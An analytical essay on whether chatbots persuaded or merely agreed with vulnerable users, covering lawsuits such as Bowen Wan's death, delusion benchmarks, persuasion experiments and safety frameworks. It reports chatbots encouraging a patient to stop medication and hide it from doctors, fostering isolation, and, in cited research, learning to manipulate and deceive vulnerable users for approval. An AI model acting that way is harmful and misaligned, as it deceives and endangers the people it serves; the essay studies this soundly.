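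Shen and colleagues found that all three versions of ChatGPT they tested, including GPT-5, had high rates of inappropriate or partly appropriate replies, according to JAMA Network's press release, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. GPT-5 did better than the free version, but the margins of error overlapped. The figure in Dolan's (2026) headline, *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, most likely compares the free version's replies to psychotic and to ordinary messages. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* quotes the researchers calling the rates unacceptable by clinical standards.

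Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the figure of 65 to 80 per cent, because it depends on messages from real users that only the company can read. But later models do look much better in independent tests, including GPT-5.2 Instant in Lee's and GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*.

The newest models in these tests were all available by early May 2026. On real conversations, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 1.2 per cent of replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1 per cent and Grok 4.20 in 62.3 per cent. None of these tests covers the newer models that developers have released since then.

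### How far to trust the scores

Almost every test runs through the API, which almost no ordinary user uses. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less, and it behaved worse on the website. A ranking of models tested through the API could therefore differ from a ranking of the products people use.

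Using AI models as judges is less of a worry than it might seem. *DelusionEval* used an OpenAI model as judge, and OpenAI's newest models did best, which could be a sign of bias. But in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main results were the same whoever did the grading. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the behaviours, and each agreed more with the GPT-5 judge than with the other human.

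The choice of scenario changes the result more. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best scores of the eight models in psychosis-bench but was among the four worst in the month-long test. The user in psychosis-bench moves from small talk to a dangerous plan in 12 turns, while the man in the month-long test deteriorates so gradually that no single message stands out. A model that refuses to go along with an obvious delusion can still miss one that develops slowly.

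Tests that include only disturbed users have another weakness, since a chatbot that treated every user as possibly psychotic would pass them. Shen and colleagues also included ordinary statements, which guards against this.

Even *DelusionEval* could not fully reproduce the original conditions. When its researchers reran GPT-4o on the old conversations, 50.3 per cent of its replies contained delusional content, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original transcripts. They had picked the worst stretches, so some drop was inevitable. The rerun also lacked the standing instructions and stored memories the original users had, and the researchers warn that their test may understate what happens in real use. Replacing names for privacy may also have left clues that the conversation was a test.

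Developers can also train a model to pass the tests. The psychosis-bench scripts are public, as are Lee's conversation and the test messages that follow it, so a company could improve its scores without changing much else. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed a delusion in only 0.2 per cent of replies. But when Naveed and Fain used it without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7 per cent of the time on a set of survey questions, and often dropped correct answers under pressure. OpenAI seems to have taught this model to recognise the kind of conversations that ended in lawsuits, but left much of its ordinary readiness to agree in place.

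## What is the strongest evidence that the chatbots were persuading?

The evidence for persuasion comes mainly from real conversations, because tests with scripted users can't show how a chatbot's replies affect a real person. Lawyers and journalists have reported chatbots introducing false claims that users never made, arguing doubting users back into a belief, and urging users to keep away from family and doctors. Agreement can explain why a chatbot would repeat and praise a user's idea, but it can't easily explain these behaviors.

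### New claims, overruled doubts and advice to keep away

Sam Nelson's family sued OpenAI over his death from an accidental overdose. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, their lawyers allege that when he told ChatGPT one drug had made him feel sick, it suggested, unprompted, a second drug to settle the nausea. They say it didn't warn him that the combination would probably kill him.

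If that account is right, Nelson hadn't proposed anything for the chatbot to agree with. But a careless pharmacist can also volunteer dangerous advice, and that is persuasion only if the pharmacist wants the customer to take the drug. So a false claim that the chatbot introduces rules out simple agreement, but doesn't show that the chatbot was steering towards anything.

Lawyers in the Raine case counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT, according to Hendrix (2025), *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. ChatGPT may have kept returning to the subject, but chatbots also often write at greater length than users, and the more than 100 referrals to help that OpenAI cites probably added to the count. OpenAI also says that Raine disguised his intentions to get past the warnings and that the complaint quotes the chats selectively, as The Decoder's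 *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. The count would be more informative if someone sorted the 1,275 mentions into warnings, sympathy and encouragement.

Jacob Irwin's case resembles Allan Brooks's in how ChatGPT responded to doubts. Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum with no earlier mental health diagnosis, came to believe that he could bend time through a theory of faster-than-light travel. Black Enterprise's *ChatGPT Admits To Driving Man On The Spectrum Into Manic Episode* reports that he asked ChatGPT to find flaws in the theory and that it encouraged him instead. When he began to show signs of mania, it told him he was fine. He went into hospital twice that May.

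He had asked ChatGPT for the flaws, and an obedient chatbot would have listed them. ChatGPT instead gave him the answer he probably hoped for, which is still a kind of agreement. His mother later asked it to "self-report what went wrong", and it said it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. Her question assumed that something had gone wrong, so this admission is evidence as weak as the confession Eugene Torres obtained.

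Advice to keep away from other people is the hardest of the three to explain as agreement, because few users ask for it. The Raines' lawyers write that ChatGPT was "drawing him away from his real-life support system" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). Torres reported similar advice about his family and friends. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him false advice about recurring dizziness and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, and that he suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lung as a result (Business Standard).

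### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan's case includes all three behaviours and is unusually well documented. Wan was a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer who lived in Seattle and had had epilepsy since she was 14. She died on 12 February 2026. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October.

The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), so reporters rather than lawyers chose many of the published quotations. She wrote at least some of the messages in Chinese, so some of the English wording is a translation.

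The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT's medical advice led to tragedy* reprints the newspaper's account. Wan's seizures had returned after years under control, and she had been on disability leave since 2021. She rarely went out and confided mainly in her parents by phone. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 for relationship advice and help with insurance. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, told the chatbot she had started to see it as a friend, and called her parents less often.

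In the spring of 2025, Wan and the chatbot developed a plan together. Wan wanted a lower dose of a new antidepressant than her doctor thought useful. The chatbot said that he could prescribe what he liked and that she could "start microdosing as you see fit". She suggested cutting up the pills without telling him. The chatbot approved, calling this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard the term. When Wan and the chatbot discussed asking for a liquid version, it advised against raising the matter again because the doctor would resist.

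In November 2025 Wan learned that Amazon would lay her off, and she needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States. She worried that lamotrigine, which controlled her seizures, was slowing her speech and would hurt her chances in interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose, and it called the idea reasonable. When she asked how low she could go and how fast, it drew up schedules that would take her off the drug within weeks.

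At first it also suggested she consult a doctor, but within hours it was praising her for no longer relying on a prescription. When she said she distrusted her doctors, it told her that their advice often came from "risk aversion" rather than concern for what was best for her. It called hiding the plan from her primary care doctor a "solid avoidance strategy". Her parents' lawyers say it also praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed the plan, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that the drug was clearly working and that he would never have considered taking her off it.

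A few days after she began, Wan had trouble understanding what she was reading. ChatGPT said her brain was returning to "its own regulatory rhythm". The next day she found herself in bed and couldn't remember deciding to go there, and ChatGPT said her brain had entered a "low-power mode" before sleep. She later had a long seizure while her father was pleading with her on the phone to listen to her doctor. When she asked the chatbot the next day whether she should slow down, it told her not to worry too much about her health.

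The newspaper counted at least 158 messages in which she voiced concern about coming off the drug. Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that the chatbot occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. In her last days she asked whether she should start taking the drug again. The Insider, a Russian outlet, quotes the chatbot telling her to stay off the drug the next day and to hold out even though she was sleeping badly and her speech was slow. Știrile ProTV's *O tânără din SUA a fost găsită moartă*, in Romanian, reports the same exchange. When she asked about a headache on 11 February, the chatbot said it was part of her brain's recovery.

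OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. He said that newer versions are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, though it can help people understand health information and prepare for appointments. By late October OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court.

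The medical examiner recorded Wan's cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test after her death found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the lowest level at which it normally works. That supports her parents' claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, but Wan had severe epilepsy and had had seizures despite treatment before. A court will need medical evidence on whether she would have survived if she had kept taking the drug. Her father also said that she had changed her medication on her own at times, so she might have tried to stop taking it without ChatGPT.

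### Her wish, its plan or an argument?

Validation explains the beginning of this story well. Wan raised the idea, wanted to think more clearly for her interviews, and pushed for a faster and larger reduction. The chatbot encouraged her at each step, and encouraged her distrust of doctors after she expressed it. Business Standard presents the case as a possible example of sycophancy, though it notes that the research it cites doesn't prove sycophancy caused her death.

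Validation explains the 158 worries less well. Some invited reassurance, such as her question the day after the seizure, "Maybe it's not a major issue?", and an agreeable chatbot would give it. But her question about starting the drug again had two agreeable answers, and the chatbot gave the one that kept to the plan. She was tired and frightened by then, and permission to stop would probably have been a relief.

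Self-consistency better explains that reply. The chatbot had written the schedules and described her symptoms as signs of recovery, so telling her to restart would have contradicted weeks of its own advice. This explanation fits the pattern in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, and GPT-4o's worsening replies in the test by Nicholls and colleagues. Wan's parents say she was using GPT-4o.

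But self-consistency can explain only why the chatbot kept to its position, not why Wan kept to hers despite her symptoms. The messages suggest that the chatbot's explanations helped persuade her. Much as a skilled persuader handles objections, the chatbot presented each new symptom, which was a reason to stop, as a sign that the plan was working. It also gave her a reason to discount her doctors, who would have told her otherwise.

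This only just falls outside the narrow sense of persuasion, because ChatGPT took its position from Wan in January. By February the position was settled and Wan no longer plainly held it, but ChatGPT defended it against her. A friend who holds someone to a diet also argues for what that person wanted earlier, but usually because the person asked them to. Wan doesn't ask ChatGPT in any of the published messages to keep her to the plan if she wavered.

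Putting her question about restarting the drug to GPT-4o in a new conversation would help show how much its earlier replies contributed to the answer she received.

### A model that learned to manipulate a few users

Wan's messages can't show how a chatbot comes to argue this way. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval could be one cause. They trained language models in simulations of everyday uses and rewarded replies that simulated users rated highly, with the ratings standing in for real users' thumbs-up clicks. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings.

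Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

An invented example shows why training can have this effect. Suppose that a manipulative reply raises the rating by one point with a vulnerable user and lowers it by one point with anyone else. For a model that can't tell the two groups apart, manipulating everyone changes the average rating by

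0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

so training discourages it. A model that can recognise the vulnerable users gains 0.02 points on average by manipulating them alone. The gain is small, but nothing in the ratings counts against it, so training keeps pushing in that direction. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations with such a model would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

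Ability matters in this account because the model has to detect which users are vulnerable. But the pressure to manipulate them has the same source as sycophancy, since praise and deception can both earn a user's approval. If the experiment is a good guide, a chatbot can learn both habits from the same ratings, and whether it agrees with a particular user or manipulates them may depend mainly on which earns more approval from that user.

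Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and a second model that screened out bad replies during training. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

Their users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them were vulnerable and what would please them. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT learned to single out particular users. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in its April 2025 update doesn't provide that evidence, because the company withdrew that version within days and Wan was using the model months later.

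Targeting is also hard to recognise in real conversations, because a chatbot that agrees equally with everyone will do more damage to ill or desperate people, who propose more dangerous things. To detect it, researchers would have to send a chatbot the same request from users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem. The warmth experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher came close to this, but its result for sad users could reflect either a crude form of targeting or only misplaced sympathy.

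### How well chatbots persuade when someone asks them to

Persuasion experiments directly measure a chatbot's ability to persuade by comparing the change in its users' opinions with the change in a control group's. The largest such study of political opinions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing the prompt made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less.

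The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with information, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This resembles Wan's experience, in which the chatbot confidently gave a false explanation for each symptom.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation, and no group of human persuaders matched it.

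| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

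The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can deliver. This may help explain how a chatbot could answer 158 worries in a few weeks without running out of reasons.

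Two other results more closely resemble the reported harms. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, so it influenced what people did as well as the opinions they reported. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

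### Why the experiments don't settle the cases

These experiments show that current chatbots can be very persuasive, and people who blame agreement for the harms have to accept that. But the experiments' conditions differed from those of the reported cases in important ways.

The researchers told the models which side to take and which strategy to use. Nothing in the published record suggests that OpenAI told ChatGPT to argue that Wan should stop taking her medicine. The results therefore show that the chatbots could persuade, but not that they did so in the reported cases. The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues is a little closer to those cases, because GPT-4o shifted opinions without any instruction to persuade.

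The conversations were also short, with a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes, whereas Wan had been using ChatGPT for more than two years. Repeated conversations might multiply the effect, or people might learn to discount a source that always has an answer. Wan's worries kept returning until the end, so each reassurance evidently didn't last long. This is some evidence that the chatbot hadn't fully convinced her, although each reassurance was enough to keep her going.

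The study participants had no prior relationship with the model and would lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Wan saw the chatbot as a friend and had reason to want its advice to be right, because her job prospects and her right to stay in the country seemed to depend on it. Her trust and need would have made her easier to influence. But people usually have stronger reasons to resist a bad argument when their lives are at risk than when they are asked about a policy.

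The most important difference may be where people started. Experimenters want to move people who don't yet agree, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the proposal. Wan already favoured reducing the drug. She needed somebody to talk her out of the plan, and the chatbot could have done that too. If it had used the same supply of facts to argue for calling her neurologist, its persuasive ability might have saved her.

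### Did anyone intend it?

Saying that a chatbot persuaded a user may mean that the model had a goal of its own, in which case it should have pushed different users in the same direction. The users' beliefs had almost nothing in common, since Lines believed that he was divine, Brooks that he had discovered a new mathematics, and Wan that her brain was healing. The cases are more alike in the role the chatbot took in the user's life. It presented itself to Raine as a substitute for his family, according to his parents' lawyers, and it took the place of Wan's doctors. If the chatbot had the same aim in all these conversations, it was to remain the user's main adviser.

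That pattern has other explanations. A chatbot that supports a plan doctors would oppose has to discredit the doctors to keep supporting it, so its hostility towards them may result from agreeing with the user. Lawyers also select the passages about isolation because they help a case. The chatbot sometimes directed Raine to outside help and told Wan to trust her doctors. Although Wan called her parents less, none of the published messages urges her to do so.

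The goal of persuading users may have been the company's. A business that earns more when people keep talking has a reason to build a product that keeps them talking, which can lead to products like the companion apps that pleaded with departing users. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a law firm that filed seven suits against OpenAI with the Tech Justice Law Project, accuses ChatGPT of emotionally manipulating people and isolating them from their human relationships. But the firm also alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing. Haste suggests carelessness more than a plan to manipulate users, although a careless company can still release a manipulative product.

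The chatbots may also have learned to persuade without anyone intending it. Some orchids look so much like female bees that male bees try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. Orchids don't intend to deceive bees, but those that deceived them left more offspring. Training can similarly strengthen whatever wording in a chatbot's replies earned approval. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate although the researchers rewarded only good ratings.

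The evidence fits this last explanation best, mainly because the conversations show little sign of a fixed goal. That doesn't excuse the company, which chose the rewards and could have tested for the results. But it does affect what to expect next, because a model with a goal would try another approach when developers blocked one, while a habit left over from training should weaken. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since continued training can produce behavior that looks goal-directed. When Williams and Carroll blocked the crude manipulation, some models learned subtler versions because training still rewarded it.

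### Calling steady validation persuasion

Some would say the distinction between agreeing and persuading matters little, because repeatedly telling people they are right is already a way of persuading them. El-Sayed and colleagues count reinforcing a belief as persuasion, and there is a good case for doing so. Wan went from wondering about a smaller dose to enduring one alarming symptom after another for the sake of the plan, and her mother told the New York Times that it was "like she was under a spell". To the family, it makes little difference whether the chatbot chose her course or only encouraged her to continue. The wide definition also keeps a company from avoiding responsibility by pointing out that the user had the idea first.

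If reinforcing what someone already believes counts as persuasion, the claim that chatbots persuaded these users would be true almost by definition, and the chat logs could not count as evidence for or against it. A crisis counsellor who tells a caller that her feelings make sense would also be persuading her.

The wide sense also hides a difference that matters for testing. When Wan first asked about her medicine in January, she already agreed with the position the chatbot would take, so a persuasion experiment would have measured almost no change in her view during the conversation where the harm began.

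## Would limits on persuasive ability have prevented these harms?

Even if a persuasion test would have missed the start of Bowen Wan's case, another kind of limit might have caught it, depending on what that limit tests or forbids. Most limits on persuasion appear in safety frameworks, documents in which an AI company states which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level. The European Union has added a voluntary code and a legal ban.

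### What the existing limits cover

OpenAI had a limit on persuasion from December 2023 to April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* graded models on four levels by how persuasive they were compared with people. A "medium" model was about as persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI committed to releasing only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place.

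The document also listed sample tests. In one, which resembles the reported cases, people would talk for a long time to a digital "friend", and researchers would see whether it changed their political views more than a human friend did. OpenAI offered these tests only as illustrations and left the results blank.

In August 2024 OpenAI published a persuasion rating of medium for GPT-4o, which was low enough under its persuasion limit to keep the model on sale. The limit was still in force when Michael Lines attempted suicide in March 2025 and when Adam Raine died on 11 April. Both were using GPT-4o, so the limit applied to the model involved but didn't prevent either harm.

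OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of danger four days after Raine's death. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

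OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules against political campaigning with its products, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models already had a medium rating on persuasion. Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

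The reported deaths fall far short of thousands, but thousands of people might have been gravely harmed. If chatbots had seriously worsened the illness of one in a hundred of the 560,000 ChatGPT users who may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be 5,600 people. Nobody knows the real share. Even at that scale, the harm would probably not meet the last criterion, because it builds slowly and doctors can often treat it.

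When OpenAI tests for the dangers it still tracks, it tries to elicit the most a model can do, using versions that almost never refuse. That makes sense for weapons, since an attacker will try to get around refusals, but it would reveal little about a chatbot that harms people through its ordinary manner. OpenAI's framework makes some room for dispositions, because it lists the "ability and propensity" to underperform on safety tests as a research subject.

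OpenAI has not returned persuasion to its Preparedness Framework in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September that a new model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but the reasons given in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern hacking ability and the monitoring of models. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

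A written rule may change little if nobody tests whether the model follows it. OpenAI added a rule against sycophancy to its Model Spec in February 2025, about two weeks before GPT-4o told Lines that he might be going through a spiritual calling.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" over a series of interactions, and if this is likely to cause harm "at severe scale" beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and places it under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to do harm.

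A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of persuasive ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes the design, in which researchers record people's views, randomly assign them to a model or to a comparison without AI, and then measure their views again, along with their behavior. Some participants talk to a model that researchers have explicitly steered, while others talk to one steered less explicitly.

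Google released Gemini 3 Pro about two months after adopting its persuasion threshold. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, that model was among the most likely to endorse a user's delusions. A company can evidently adopt such a threshold and still release a chatbot that reinforces delusions.

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four named risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This risk concerns the manipulation of large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, though the code emphasises influence that builds over many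 turns without the person noticing.

The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't depend on a company's own tests. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, where this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions can apply when a system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that is not its objective. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

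The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits these cases better than any company threshold. Sewell Setzer and Raine were minors, Lines had bipolar disorder and Wan had epilepsy. But all four lived in the United States, and Pierre, the Belgian user, died two years before the ban took effect. In a similar case, a European regulator would have to show that the system exploited the vulnerability and distorted what the person did. That requires establishing what the person would have done without the chatbot, and nobody has established that in these cases.

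### Three kinds of limit, three cases

Existing texts combine three approaches: testing how far a model changes attitudes, training it to be less persuasive, and blocking manipulative replies. The table applies each approach to Setzer's attachment to a character, Allan Brooks's belief in his new mathematics, and Wan's decision to stop taking her epilepsy drug. The entries are deductions from the published facts.

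| Case | Test of attitude change | Training that weakens persuasive skill | Block on manipulative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Would miss it, because the harm didn't depend on changing an opinion | Probably no help, because a few loving lines took little skill | Might catch the character's claim that it would die if it lost him |
| Brooks | Would miss it, unless the test lasted for weeks | Some help, because a weaker model might have built a less convincing theory | Probably no help, because praise and false mathematics look like enthusiastic assistance |
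| Wan | Would miss it, because she agreed from the start | Some help, because the chatbot might have had fewer explanations for her symptoms | Would probably catch the advice to hide the plan from a doctor, but not the false reassurance |

A test of attitude change would have caught none of the three cases, and a stricter cap wouldn't have made the test more relevant to them. To exclude GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to bar models about as persuasive as an ordinary person, which would probably exclude every leading chatbot now on sale. A framework also binds only the company that writes it, so OpenAI's wouldn't have covered Setzer, who was using Character.AI.

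Weakening the model's persuasive skill looks more likely to have helped Brooks and Wan. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when its replies were limited to human length and speed, so shorter replies might be one way to make a model less persuasive. But in Chandra and colleagues' model, limiting the facts a flattering chatbot can use protects users only if the chatbot can't invent evidence, and ChatGPT invented a lot of evidence for both Brooks and Wan.

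Pierre's death suggests that a chatbot needs little ability to do serious harm. Eliza, the character he talked to, ran on a system derived from GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was far less capable than any version of ChatGPT. This is a single case, and his distress about the climate began long before he talked to Eliza. But it supports the assumption behind the argument against persuasion limits, that a less skilful model could have done as much harm by agreeing with users.

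A block on manipulative output would have the best chance of catching the character Setzer talked to and the advice to deceive Wan's doctor. It would look for cues such as appeals to guilt or attempts to isolate the user. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, such cues poorly predicted how far people changed their minds, so removing them might leave much of the influence in place. The block would also interfere with fiction, where a character who can't bear to be parted from her lover is usually harmless.

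### Were the limits meant for cases like these?

These rules have other purposes. OpenAI wrote its persuasion category with elections, scams and influence operations in mind. Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model, and the European code concerns large populations. Failing to stop one man from believing that he has broken the internet's encryption doesn't make a rule against mass political manipulation defective.

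This is fair to the people who drafted the rules, but it implies that persuasion limits would have missed the harms. It also leaves open which rule was supposed to catch them. OpenAI says its other safety work covers less severe risks, but in April 2025 none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. That gap narrowed in October 2025, when OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests.

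A more ambitious reply is that a persuasion test could include long conversations with vulnerable users. The existing texts allow this. Google's threshold refers to changes "over the course of interactions", and OpenAI's digital friend was already a step toward such a test. National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk* uses Wan's case to urge companies to test how their systems respond to vulnerable users and in extended conversations.

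Such a test would have to include vulnerable users on purpose. If researchers chose simulated users at random, and 0.07 per cent showed signs of psychosis or mania, the chance of including at least one in n conversations would be

1 − 0.9993ⁿ

and it would take about 4,300 conversations to make that chance 95 per cent. Tests such as psychosis-bench avoid the problem by making every user vulnerable. GPT-4o did badly on several tests of this kind, so OpenAI would have had a clear warning if it had run one before release.

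These tests would probably have caught conversations like those of Brooks and Lines, and perhaps Wan's if the script had included a patient who wavers. Catching Setzer's would have required a simulated teenager in a romance. But such tests score the chatbot's replies, because a simulated user has no beliefs to change. They therefore test for sycophancy and poor safeguards, even if a company calls them manipulation tests. They would have been useful under either name, so the evidence counts more against limits on persuasive ability than against all rules labeled "persuasion" or "manipulation".

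### Persuasion that corrects false beliefs

A model that can talk someone into a belief may also be able to talk someone out of one. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024) with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue them out of it. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject.

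Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was no smaller two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The effect held even for people who said the theory was important to how they saw the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

Later experiments support the result and help to explain it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a chatbot, which was equally persuasive when they thought it was a human expert. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence. The same researchers took part in all three studies, so replication by an unconnected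 group would be stronger evidence.

Persuasive ability can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that 2,724 Americans were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theories about as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version had very similar effects. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting the theories.

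Requiring chatbots to be accurate may therefore be a better limit than capping their persuasive skill, because it weakens the case for a false belief more than the case against it. It would not fully protect users, since the flattering chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated could mislead people even with only true facts.

Training a chatbot to be less persuasive would probably also make it worse at correcting users, since persuasion and correction both depend on supplying relevant facts. But a chatbot must be willing to disagree before it can correct anyone. Gemini helped to end Brooks's belief by telling him that his theory was almost certainly false, which took no special persuasive skill. ChatGPT could presumably have told him the same thing, but it did not until Gemini had answered.

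The results are much less certain to carry over to clinical delusions. A conspiracy theory usually concerns public events, so the model can cite public evidence about the collapse of a building or the safety of a vaccine. No such evidence bears directly on whether Lines was the Son of Man. The participants were also ordinary survey-takers who agreed to discuss their belief, whereas delusions by definition resist evidence.

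Clinicians generally avoid arguing directly with a delusional patient, because it can damage trust and make the patient defend the belief more strongly. Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis does examine the evidence for a belief, but gently and over months, and its average benefit is modest. A model that gave someone in a manic episode a long list of counter-arguments might not help, or might become part of the delusion.

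Some beliefs that develop in chatbot conversations may be more like conspiracy theories than symptoms of illness. Brooks's belief rested largely on what ChatGPT had told him about his mathematics, so removing that support could be enough to end it. Someone whose belief comes mainly from illness would probably need medical treatment first. No published trial appears to have tested either possibility with patients.

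### Rules aimed at agreement and attachment

American officials have mostly focused on chatbots' manner rather than their persuasive power. In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies through their national association, calling "sycophantic and delusional GenAI" a danger to the public, including children (quoted in Au Yeung and colleagues). They asked for independent audits to check for such outputs and for companies to notify users exposed to them. The letter had no legal force, but it made sycophancy central to a regulatory demand.

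The state laws on companion chatbots don't mention sycophancy. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026.

- New York requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person.
- California requires a similar procedure for suicide and self-harm. Users whom the company knows to be minors must receive a reminder every three hours to take a break. People whom a violation has injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

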